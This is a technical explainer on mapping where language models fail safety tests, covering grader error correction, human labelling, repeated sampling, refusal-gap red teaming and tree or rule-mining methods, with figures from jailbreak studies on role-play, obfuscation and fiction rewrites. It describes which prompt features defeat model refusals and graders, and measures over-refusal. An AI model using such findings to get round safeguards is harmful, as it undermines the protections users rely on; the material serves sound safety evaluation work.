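The scoring judge without criteria got the failure rate exactly right because its 16 misses cancelled its 16 false alarms. A map made from its labels could still be badly wrong, since the misses and false alarms may fall in different regions. Its rate also depends on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 and above as failures gives 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some studies do, gives 1.3%.

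Two of the graders disagreed about which model was weaker. By the human labels, the models had similar failure rates, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and its Llama-3 figure was low mostly because it missed 14 harmful responses to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%. It wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses, of which the phrase list classed 32 as refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. Using this grader to map Llama-3's failures by type of harm would have produced a weapons region consisting largely of refusals.

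These human labels come from one person, who could not check every claim in the responses, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. Mu compared six graders using other researchers' existing labels for two datasets: JailbreakQR, with 400 pairs of requests and responses, and JailMeter-Eva, with 330 pairs and no plain refusals. Five of the six graders need a general-purpose model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences in results would come from the grading method. Mu chose an uncensored version of Qwen because an ordinary model might refuse to grade harmful text.

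JADES agreed with the human labels most often on both datasets, matching 92.3% of them on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongReject came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same researchers, which may have helped JADES on that dataset, but JailMeter-Eva comes from the team that built a competing grader.

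The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, did much worse than its 85.5% agreement with people on JailMeter-Eva suggests. Only 73 of the 330 responses there are failures, so a grader that never flagged anything would agree with people 77.9% of the time. Mu's figures imply that this judge correctly flagged 55 of the 73 failures and wrongly flagged about 30 other responses, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

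Even JADES would struggle where failures are rare. If 5% of responses were real failures and its error rates stayed as they were on JailMeter-Eva, only about 55% of the responses it flagged would be failures. (Plain refusals are probably easier to grade than the responses in that dataset, so the real figure may be better.)

The same grader model can also give different results depending on its prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that when Sonnet, an Anthropic model, graded with twelve different prompts, the measured harmful-response rate of one target model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only the wording of the prompt, not its structure or framing, moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

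*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. It compares four graders with human labels for 6,642 responses and finds their accuracy close to chance. But people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, and the accuracy figures come from a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test, so the near-chance accuracy does not apply to the graders in general. It is still a problem for mapping failures, because rules about where models fail are drawn from flagged responses. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22% (the paper's percentages seem to be swapped).

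### Correcting a failure rate

If the error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let t be the true failure rate, r the rate the grader reports, s its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Real failures that the grader catches make up s × t of all responses, and acceptable responses that it wrongly flags make up f × (1 − t). Together they give the observed rate:

r = s × t + f × (1 − t)

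The right-hand side equals f + (s − f) × t, so solving for t gives:

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common something is when the test for it is imperfect.

If the grader in the invented data has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the corrected failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%, compared with the observed 10%. Of the 100 recorded failures, about 53 are real and 47 are false alarms. The grader missed about six other real failures.

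| Features of the prompt | Prompts | Recorded failures | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play and misspelled | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Role-play only | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Misspelled only | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Neither | 500 | 24 | 4.8% | −0.2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 5.9% |

A true rate cannot be negative, so a tester would report the −0.2% as zero. It appears because the grader happened to flag slightly fewer responses than expected from its false-positive rate.

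The grader recorded 34 failures on the 700 prompts without role-play. It would have flagged about 35 even if the target model had handled every prompt correctly, so the 34 are no evidence of a weakness outside role-play. They don't rule one out either, because the number of false alarms would typically vary by about six from one test to the next, which leaves room for a few real failures. But any common cause found among the 34 prompts would probably explain the grader's mistakes rather than the model's.

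When failures are rare, the correction depends mostly on the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the corrected overall rate is 5.9%. It would be 8.0% if the false-positive rate were 3%, and 3.6% if it were 7%. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% has a much smaller effect and raises the corrected rate only to 6.7%.

Testers have to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out. Small samples make these estimates very uncertain. If people judge 200 responses acceptable and the grader flags 5% of them, its long-run false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from about 9% down to 2%, before counting uncertainty about the sensitivity.

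Correcting an observed failure rate for grader error produces a less certain estimate when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures grader quality by Youden's J, the share of bad responses the grader flags minus the share of good responses it flags. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad responses equally often. Because the correction divides by J, the variance of the corrected rate grows roughly as 1/J². An error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points after correction at J = 0.85, and five points at J = 0.2.

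### Errors that differ between regions

The corrected table assumed that the grader makes the same errors everywhere. Under that assumption, the observed difference between any two regions is:

r₁ − r₂ = (s − f) × (t₁ − t₂)

If the true rates are equal, the observed rates differ only by chance. If the true rates differ, uniform grader errors shrink the difference but keep the order, as long as s is greater than f. With enough data, a tester can correct for this shrinkage. In the invented data, the correction widens the gap between misspelled role-play and prompts with neither feature from 40 to 47 percentage points.

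If a grader's error rate varies by region, the map can show a weakness that does not exist. Suppose the target model never fails, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of ordinary responses but 45% of responses to misspelled role-play, perhaps because it misclassifies a villain's threats in a story as real. The map would show a strong weakness in misspelled role-play, and testing more prompts would only make it look more certain. Grader errors can also hide a real weakness. If the true failure rate in that region is 47%, but the grader catches only a tenth of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other responses, the observed rate is about 7%, and the weakness almost disappears from the map.

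Testers like to map role-play and obfuscation, and both affect graders. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety classifiers on Chinese responses from four target models. They rewrote 538 plain queries in 21 ways to get 8,877 more. On three role-play templates, the classifier PolyGuard flagged at least 98.7% of the safe responses as unsafe. By the reference labels, only 10% to 13% of responses to those templates were unsafe, but a map made with PolyGuard would show nearly 100%.

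PolyGuard generally grades this data poorly, and a tester would probably notice. The other classifiers look more usable, since the median false-positive rate was 7.7% over all rewritten queries, but it rose to 41.9% on one kind of obfuscated query. On two other kinds, the best of the seven classifiers caught only 26% of the unsafe responses. The target models also failed most often on those two kinds, with average failure rates of 91% and 70%.

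Some of this may reflect different rules about what counts as unsafe. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe, including a sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. A classifier with a narrower policy could reasonably label that translation safe. Their reference labels also come mainly from strong language models, with three experts checking samples. Neither point seems enough to explain why false-positive rates differ so much between kinds of query.

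Automated graders can label the same content differently when it is rewritten as fiction. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote existing responses as storytelling. People's judgments hardly changed, but the share of harmful responses that graders missed rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard's false alarm rate instead rose by 6 points. The same set of stories could therefore look like a safe region with one grader and a weak one with another.

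The best evidence on grading across languages is a joint test by government AI safety institutes, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The test compared a language-model judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, but on 5% or less in English. A map of safety failures by language could easily show differences of that size between two languages in which the target model behaves equally well.

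The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of another person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model listed the requirements for the sample and recommended legal advice. The automated judge accepted the response because of the warning, while the human annotator thought the level of detail encouraged the test.

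Researchers often cannot see such differences in their own results. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that report a grader's reliability only as a single figure across all languages. One of these studies checked only whether the grader ranked the same responses in the same order five times.

Correcting every region with the same error rates does not help, and may do harm. Fiedler tested this with accuracy scores on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. With a gap like this, applying the judge's error rates on one model to both can produce a confident but wrong ranking. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic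 applies to two regions of one model's prompts.

### Human labels inside each region

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses from every region the map highlights, and from outside those regions for comparison. The annotators should not see the grader's labels. The sample also has to include responses the grader passed, because checking only flagged responses, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did to save effort, shows how many are false alarms but not how many failures the grader missed.

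In the invented region of misspelled role-play, the grader flagged 45 responses and passed 55. Suppose a person reads 20 of each, agrees with 16 of the 20 flags, and finds one failure among the 20 that the grader passed. The estimated number of failures is:

45 × 16/20 + 55 × 1/20 = 36 + 2.75 ≈ 39

The region is real, with an estimated failure rate of about 39%. If the person had agreed with only 4 of the 20 flags, the estimate would be 12%, and most of the apparent failures would have been grader errors. Neither estimate depends on error rates elsewhere. Since the region has only 100 responses, reading them all would be better still.

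The comparison group needs more checking. Outside this region, the grader flagged 55 responses and passed 845, so finding one missed failure in a sample of 50 passed responses would suggest about 17 among all 845.

Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in the whole region − grader's rate in the sample)

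Suppose people label 40 responses drawn at random from the region and find failures in 37.5% of them. The grader flagged 50% of those 40 responses but only 45% of the region, so the sample probably overstates the failure rate and the estimate should come down a little. With λ = 0.8, it falls by 0.8 × 5 percentage points, to 33.5%. The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero for a poor grader. This method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula in Fiedler's simulations, particularly with weak graders.

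Adding graders is cheaper than adding people and helps find doubtful cases. In the test by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders passed 918 of the 1,040 responses, and 39 of the 48 real failures were among the 112 on which they disagreed. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which graders agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels, so people should label some of the cases where the graders agree.

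People make labelling mistakes too. Some annotators in the institutes' test changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. It helps to have two or three people label each response and to report how often they agree, since no grader can be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to check it.

### One response is a small sample

A model's output is partly random, so a test that samples one response per prompt will usually miss a failure that occurs in only 2% of responses to that prompt. Sampling 50 independent responses would reveal it about 64% of the time.

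Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. The share of requests with at least one recorded failure rose steadily as they collected more responses and as they increased the randomness of those responses. Lin, Suri and colleagues, in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, compared a model's single default response with a search through many of its possible responses. The search raised the share of prompts with a failure from 25% to 39% on one set for Llama 3.1, and from 13% to 47% on another set for Qwen 3. They add that a search that finds no failures shows how much the testers examined, but does not prove that the model is safe.

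These figures measure something different from the failure rates in a map. One response to each of 100 prompts is enough for a fair estimate of how often responses in a region fail. But if 45 of the responses fail, that sample cannot show whether 45 of the prompts always produce failures or all 100 do so 45% of the time. A developer would want to know which, because the first pattern suggests that some unrecorded feature separates the 45 from the rest. Repeating each prompt a few times would distinguish the two patterns. For estimating the region's average failure rate, though, it is usually better to spend the budget on new prompts than on more responses to old ones.

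Repetition also gives the grader more chances to be wrong. With a false-positive rate of 5% and independent errors, a model that never fails would have at least one flagged response on about 40% of prompts after ten tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares several methods, one of which makes up to 10,000 tries per request. On one model, that method had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. For a map, the simplest approach is to record the share of responses to each prompt that the grader flagged, and to correct it like any other rate.

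### The refusal gap

A test for over-refusal depends on judging both whether the model refused and whether the request was harmless. In *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) study disagreements between the target model and an outside grader about which requests deserve a refusal, which they call the refusal gap.

| | Grader rates the request safe | Grader rates the request unsafe |
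|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses** | Gap: over-refusal | Agreement |
| **Model does not refuse** | Agreement | Gap: under-refusal |

Chen and colleagues detect refusals with a probe, a small program that reads the target model's internal activity. The probe can recognise a refusal without relying on particular phrases, but it only works on models whose internals are open to the tester. The outside grader gives each request a score u from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). An over-refusal counts for 1 − u and an under-refusal for u, so clear disagreements count for more than borderline ones. The researchers then train another language model to write prompts that maximise this disagreement, with extra weight on whichever kind has been rarer.

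The gap shows that the model's response doesn't match the grader's classification of the request, and either may be wrong. If the grader misclassifies "How to kill a python process" as violent, a helpful answer counts as under-refusal. If it labels a dangerous request in harmless-looking language as safe, a correct refusal counts as over-refusal. A program that searches for large gaps will find the grader's errors along with the model's, so people need to check both the requests and the responses.

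Small grading errors matter when measuring over-refusal because over-refusal can be rare. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and 2% of the requests that the grader labels harmless are in fact harmful. The measured over-refusal rate is then about 3%, and two thirds of the recorded cases are correct refusals.

Refusals can also be harder to detect in some languages. Vij and colleagues found that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, a model sometimes only steered the user towards something legal. Searching for English-style refusal phrases, even well-translated ones, would miss many of these refusals, and so underestimate over-refusal and overestimate harmful compliance in those languages.

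## How do decision trees and rule miners find failure regions?

With more than a few features, the tester needs a program to find the combinations where the model often fails. A decision tree splits the prompts by one feature at a time until failures are concentrated in some of the groups. Rule miners search directly for combinations of features. Both methods assume the labels are correct, so a grader that misjudges role-play will produce a rule about role-play. The calculations below also assume that the 100 failures recorded in the invented data are labelled correctly.

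### Growing a tree on the invented data

A classification tree starts with all the prompts in one group, the root. The program tries splitting the root on each feature, keeps the split that best separates failures from other responses, and repeats this in each new group. A group that it doesn't split is called a leaf.

To compare splits, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity. For a group with failure rate p:

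Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

This is the chance that two responses drawn at random from the group (with the first put back before the second draw) have different labels. It is 0 when all the responses have the same label and highest, at 0.5, when half are failures. The root has a failure rate of 10%, so its impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Splitting on role-play produces a group of 300 prompts with a failure rate of 22% and an impurity of 0.3432, and a group of 700 with a rate of 4.9% and an impurity of 0.0924. The average, weighted by group size, is:

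0.3 × 0.3432 + 0.7 × 0.0924 = 0.1677

Splitting on role-play therefore lowers the impurity by about 0.0123. Splitting on misspelling gives failure rates of 18.3% and 6.4% and lowers the impurity by about 0.0060, so the tree splits on role-play first.

With two groups and two labels, there is a shorter formula for the reduction:

reduction = 2 × a × (1 − a) × d²

Here a is the share of prompts in one of the groups and d is the rate difference between them. Under this formula, trees favour large groups, so they can choose a split that isolates a large, mild weakness over one that isolates a small, severe weakness. If 1% of prompts had a failure rate 50 percentage points above the rest, splitting them off would lower the impurity by only 0.0050, less than the rather weak split on misspelling does.

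The program now does the same in each branch. Each reduction in the table is multiplied by its branch's share of the prompts, so all four figures are comparable.

| Group | Feature tried | Reduction in impurity |
|---|---|---:|
| All prompts | Role-play | 0.0123 |
| All prompts | Misspelled | 0.0060 |
| Role-play | Misspelled | 0.0159 |
| No role-play | Misspelled | 0.000001 |

The second split, inside the role-play branch, achieves more than the first. In the other branch, misspelling makes almost no difference, and the program should stop there. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule:

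- **Role-play and misspelled:** 45 failures in 100 prompts (45%).
- **Role-play, not misspelled:** 21 failures in 200 prompts (10.5%).
- **No role-play:** 34 failures in 700 prompts (4.9%).

Trees can also use numerical features. If the tester had recorded the number of misspelled words, the program would try every cutoff and might choose "more than four".

Tree software usually labels each leaf with the most common outcome among its prompts. In this tree, all three leaves are labelled "no failure", even the one with a 45% failure rate. The tree therefore classifies 90% of prompts correctly, the same as a program that always predicts "no failure". The useful output for a map is the failure rate in each leaf.

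### Stopping in time

Without limits, a tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only failures or no failures, or until the features run out. With enough features, it produces rules with 100% precision and a support of one or two prompts. Testers can prevent this in several ways, most of which need care when failures are rare.

A minimum leaf size rejects any split that would create too small a group. If the overall failure rate is 10%, a random group of five prompts has about an 8% chance of containing at least two failures, which the map would show as a rate of 40% or more. A tree that considers hundreds of such groups will find many with rates this high by chance. But a minimum of 150 would also rule out the 100 misspelled role-play prompts, leaving only the 22% rule for role-play. The right size depends on how rare failures are. To contain five failures on average, a leaf needs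 50 prompts when the overall rate is 10% and 500 when it is 1%.

A tree's maximum depth limits the number of conditions in a rule. A tree needs a depth of at least two to find "role-play and misspelled". Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth ten can have up to 1,024 leaves, which is more than the number of prompts in the invented data.

Pruning cuts back a tree after it has grown. The usual method, cost-complexity pruning, looks for the version of the tree with the lowest value of:

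remaining impurity + α × number of leaves

The tester sets α, the penalty for each leaf, usually by growing trees on part of the data and measuring how well they predict the rest. In the invented data, any α above about 0.000001 removes the pointless split outside role-play. The remaining three-leaf tree stays intact until α reaches about 0.014, when it is pruned back to the root. No value of α leaves only the role-play split, because most of that split's benefit depends on the second split.

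This is a reason to grow the tree first and prune it later. A program that stopped whenever a split lowered the impurity by less than 0.015 would reject the split on role-play (0.0123) and never reach the better one below it (0.0159).

Pruning can also discard useful rules if it measures error by the number of mislabelled prompts. Every leaf in the example has the label "no failure", so the tree mislabels the same 100 prompts with or without its splits. Pruning by that count would delete the entire tree, including the rule with the 45% failure rate.

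Class weights are one way around this. The tester counts each failure nine times, which gives the 100 failures the same total weight as the 900 other responses. Misspelled role-play then has a weighted failure share of 405/460, or 88%. The share is 51% for role-play without misspellings and 31% for prompts without role-play. With these weights, a leaf is labelled "failure" whenever its unweighted failure rate is above 10%, which is the same as a lift above 1. The weights are fine for choosing splits, but the reported failure rate should come from the raw counts, which still give 45% rather than 88%.

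### When a greedy tree misses the region

A tree is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available now without checking what the split makes possible later. That worked in the invented data because role-play raises the failure rate even without misspellings. Suppose that the same 1,000 prompts had failed in a different pattern:

| Features of the prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
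|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play and misspelled | 100 | 24 | 24.0% |
| Role-play only | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Misspelled only | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Neither | 500 | 64 | 12.8% |

Role-play prompts now fail 10% of the time (30 of 300), and so do all other prompts (70 of 700). Misspelled and correctly spelled prompts also both fail 10% of the time. Splitting on either feature doesn't lower the impurity, so the tree either stops at the root or splits on an irrelevant feature whose failure rates differ by chance. A program that scores every pair of features immediately finds the region with the 24% failure rate.

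Such exact cancellation is unlikely, but features can have opposite effects in different groups. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares failure rates before and after testers apply jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals. Jailbreaks raised the rate for violent crimes from 1.56% to at least 14.78%, but lowered the rate for sexual content from 20.31% to 17.67%. An average over all types of harm would hide the drop for sexual content.

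Dilution is probably a more common problem than cancellation. Suppose only 20 of the 300 role-play prompts are misspelled, half of those fail, and every other group fails 10% of the time. Role-play prompts then fail 12.7% of the time overall, compared with 10% for the rest. About one in five irrelevant features covering the same number of prompts would show a gap at least that large by chance, so a tree with twenty candidate features might well split on an irrelevant one first.

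Trees also describe separate weaknesses clumsily. If a model fails on misspelled role-play and, for unrelated reasons, on weapons requests in languages other than English, two rules are enough to describe both weaknesses. A tree that splits first on role-play has to test for language and weapons twice, once among the role-play prompts without misspellings and again among the prompts without role-play. It ends up with seven leaves, and the second weakness is divided between two of them.

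### Searching for rules directly

Decision-rule learners build a list of rules one at a time. RIPPER, a widely used one, starts with the rarer label. It adds conditions to a rule as long as they improve it, prunes the rule on held-out data, removes the prompts it covers, and learns the next rule from the remaining prompts.

On the invented data, a learner of this kind would start with "role-play and misspelled", leaving 900 prompts with 55 failures. If the next rule is "role-play", its failure rate is 10.5% rather than 22%, because the first rule has already removed the misspelled role-play prompts. Anyone who reads the second rule without the first will misunderstand it. RIPPER is also designed to predict labels correctly, and common versions reject a rule that is wrong more than half the time. They would discard the first rule, which has a 45% failure rate, unless the tester gave failures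 extra weight.

Association rule miners list every rule that meets a minimum support and a minimum confidence, which is another name for precision. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) describes using them on conventional programs to find rules of the form "A ⇒ failing", where A is a sequence of code blocks that ran during a test.

Many miners calculate a rule's "support" from only the rows that satisfy both halves of the rule, here the prompts that have the features and also fail. By that count, the rule for misspelled role-play has a support of 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%, and no rule about failures can exceed 10%. Even a 5% minimum would remove the most useful rule in the data. It is safer to set the minimum on the number of prompts with the features, whether or not they fail.

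The minimum also makes the search fast. If too few prompts contain role-play, too few contain role-play and any other feature, so the miner can skip every longer rule that includes role-play. This is called the Apriori principle, after an early algorithm that used it.

Subgroup discovery ranks groups by a score that usually increases with both failure rate and group size. One standard score, weighted relative accuracy, is the number of failures in a group beyond the number expected at the overall rate, divided by the total number of prompts. Role-play has 66 failures against an expected 30, and misspelled role-play has 45 against an expected 10. Their scores are 0.036 and 0.035, so role-play, the broader group, ranks slightly higher.

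SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021 for finding the groups on which a machine-learning model makes the most errors, lets the user decide how much size should matter:

score = α × (lift − 1) − (1 − α) × (N/n − 1)

As before, N is the total number of prompts and n is the number that satisfy the rule. This α is unrelated to the one used in pruning. The first term rewards a high failure rate and the second penalises small groups. The whole data set scores 0. At α = 0.95, misspelled role-play scores 2.88 and role-play scores 1.02. At α = 0.7, the order reverses, with misspelled role-play at −0.25 and role-play at 0.14. SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring rules up to a chosen length, because it skips only rules whose score bounds are too low to reach the top of the list.

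| Method | What it optimises | Can rules overlap? | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | Purity of the leaves | No | Greedy |
| RIPPER | Correct labels from a short list of rules | Later rules apply only to prompts that earlier ones missed | Greedy |
| Association rule miner | Nothing: it lists all rules above its thresholds | Yes | Exhaustive |
| Subgroup discovery | A score that the user chooses | Yes | Exhaustive or approximate |
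| SliceLine | Lift, with a penalty for small groups | Yes | Exhaustive |

Overlapping rules can describe separate weaknesses without the repetition of a tree, but adding up their failures counts some of them twice. In a data set with 100 failures, the rule "role-play" contains 66 and the rule "misspelled" contains 55, which sum to 121. The rules share 45 failures, so together they account for 76.

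How far an exhaustive search is practical depends on the number of features. ASTRAL's three features allow only 629 different rules, counting those with one, two or three conditions, and a laptop can score them all almost instantly. A hundred yes-or-no features already allow more than 1.3 million rules with up to three conditions, according to Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), in *Divisi*. Their tool, also called Divisi, uses an approximate search:

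1. **Sample some rows.** The default is 100, and the user can restrict the sample to failures.
2. **Score the short rules.** For each sampled row, the program scores every one-condition rule that the row satisfies.
3. **Extend the best.** It keeps the top 50 for each score, adds a second condition that also fits the row, and then a third.
4. **Drop small groups.** By default, a group needs at least 1% of the data.
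5. **Recalculate on other data.** The scores that the user sees come from rows that played no part in the search.

A rule that covers a reasonable share of the data will almost certainly match at least one sampled row, however large the data set. On 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to a hundred times faster than an exhaustive search. But it still builds rules step by step, so it can discard a pair of features at step 3 if each looks ordinary on its own and there are more than 50 better candidates.

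Divisi also offers an interaction score, which divides a rule's failure rate by the highest failure rate of any simpler rule made from some of its conditions. For misspelled role-play, the score is 45% divided by 22%, or about 2.0. A score close to 1 means one of the conditions adds almost nothing and the tester can remove it.

### Regression with interaction terms

Logistic regression takes a different approach. It describes the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), with one equation for all the prompts:

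log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂M + b₃RM

R is 1 for role-play and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 for misspelling and 0 otherwise. The last term, the interaction, applies only when both are present. In the fit to the invented data, role-play multiplies the odds of failure by 2.3, misspelling by 1.04, and the interaction by a further 6.7. The first two effects alone would put the failure rate for misspelled role-play at about 11%.

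Regression also gives a standard confidence interval for its estimates, which a tree does not. The 95% interval for the factor of 6.7 runs from about 2.5 to 17, so the interaction is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

The main drawback is that someone has to put the interaction into the equation. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, did this with 726 harmful prompts, half of them text only and half with an image. They gave the prompts to four models, since superseded, and had people rate the responses. Across all four models, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often, at 35% against 31%, but the difference varied widely by model. For GPT-4o, the rates were 30% for text and 8% with an image, while for Qwen VL Plus they were 32% and 45%.

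Their regression captured the reversal with an interaction between model and prompt type. The coefficient for text-only prompts was +2.39 for GPT-4o, and the interaction for Qwen was −3.39, so the net coefficient for Qwen was −1.00. The regression also included attack strategy and type of harm, but no interaction between them, so it could not have shown that role-play works especially well for disinformation, for example, even if the data contained that pattern.

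A tester can include all 190 pairwise interactions among twenty features in a regression, but with only 100 failures the estimates would be too noisy to be useful without some method of shrinking most of them to zero. It often makes sense to use a tree or a rule miner to find a few candidate interactions, then estimate those by regression on new data.

### Where the approach comes from

Software testers used rules to describe failures before anyone applied them to language models. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, call such a set of rules a failure model. They wanted to identify tests that fail because the input is unreasonable. (They call these failures spurious, which is different from a spurious rule.)

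One system tested was an aircraft autopilot that should reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. A program ran simulated flights, labelled each as a pass or a failure, and used RIPPER to find the conditions for failure. One rule covered flights in which the nose pointed well down and the engine had almost no throttle for the first 300 seconds. An aircraft in that state can't climb, so the autopilot isn't at fault.

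The method found 56 rules for the autopilot that held in every relevant test, and 47 of them described unreasonable inputs according to the aircraft's handbook. For a second system, which manages network traffic, an engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules. Six were close to limits the engineer already knew. The seventh concerned the combined traffic in three priority classes, and the engineer could not have formulated it from experience alone. RIPPER could find it only because the researchers had supplied sums of traffic classes as features. A miner for language-model failures can likewise combine only the features that someone has recorded.

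Jodat and colleagues recommend decision rules over trees because rules are easier to read. On their data, trees produced 40% more rules than RIPPER, with 10% more conditions. Another reason they give for avoiding trees is repeated branches, like those in the weapons example above. The 40% figure depends partly on the settings, which they took from an earlier tree-based tool called Alhazen. A more heavily pruned tree might have been shorter. The figure also does not show that RIPPER's rules were more accurate.

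They also had to deal with unbalanced data, so their program created new inputs between existing ones with the rarer result, then ran them to get real labels. Prompts can't be interpolated in quite the same way, but a tester can write new prompts that share features with known failures, as evolutionary searches do.

*Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Hutchison, Zizyte et al., 2024) uses trees that can split on sums, products and comparisons of two variables. An ordinary tree tests one variable per split, but faults in code often depend on two. For example, a program may run out of memory when width × height exceeds a limit.

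Multiplying yes-or-no features is the same as joining them with "and". If a tree could split on role-play × misspelled, it would do so at the root of the invented data, because that split lowers the impurity by 0.0272, more than twice as much as role-play alone. It would also find the pair in the example where the two effects cancel out. However, it would have many more splits to try.

Between rounds, the program chooses new tests where the current tree is least certain, either close to earlier tests with the opposite result or far from any test with the same result. It then grows the tree again. The trees needed fewer tests than an earlier method for robot faults and described the faults more accurately.

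Hutchison and colleagues do not split groups of fewer than five tests. That minimum is reasonable for faults in code, which usually occur every time their condition holds, but five prompts are too few to estimate the failure rate of a language model that fails on 45% of prompts in its weakest region. They also prune the tree in two stages, first by cost-complexity and then by checking for splits near the top that better splits below have made unnecessary. The second stage would suit prompt data too, because it partly corrects a poor greedy choice at the start.

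### What language-model studies have predicted

No published study appears to have fitted a decision tree to a language model's graded refusals, with properties of the prompt as features and harmful compliance as the outcome. Suitable data already exist, since ASTRAL records three features and a label for each of its 1,260 prompts. DeepSeek-R1's 151 confirmed failures would be enough to fit a shallow tree, but o3-mini's 15 would be too few.

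The closest work is a demonstration by Sivaraman and colleagues, who ran Divisi on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts with two labelled responses each. They grouped the prompts' words into 5,000 clusters of related words and used the presence of each cluster as a feature. The search took about six seconds on 75,000 rows. One rule covered prompts with a word from the cluster "enforcement, personnel" and one from "law, laws". Both responses were unsafe for 84% of these prompts.

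Sivaraman and colleagues then removed each condition in turn. "Enforcement, personnel" alone had a rate of 80%, and "law, laws" alone had 52%. The interaction score is therefore only 84/80, or 1.05, and the shorter rule is nearly as good. They also found that 15.9% of prompts had one safe and one unsafe response. This share was 29% for prompts that asked for addresses and over 38% for those that also contained "try" or "trying". These are failure rules with measured rates, but they describe an existing collection of responses, not a test of one target model. The features are also single words, so a rule about "law" covers both requests for help evading the police and questions about what the law is.

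*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) also predicts the relevant outcome, whether a model refuses a prompt, but uses linear regression without interactions rather than a decision tree or rule miner. The regression used 75 features of the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model. A language model judged from the full responses which ones were refusals. On 5,326 harmful prompts, the regression predicted refusal correctly 67.3% of the time on held-out data, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common result.

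One of Habibi and colleagues' features shows why interactions might help. It was active on requests for conspiracy stories, such as a faked moon landing, and also on harmless requests to extract the subject lines of company emails. A linear equation has to give both uses the same coefficient, whereas a tree could first separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They did not test a tree, so it is unknown how much one would help.

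In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used decision trees and other classifiers to predict whether a user's message was a jailbreak attempt. The users were medical students practising on a platform where a language model plays the patient, and some of them tried to push it off task. Trained models scored each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and the classifiers made their predictions from these four scores. The labels did not depend on whether the attempt worked.

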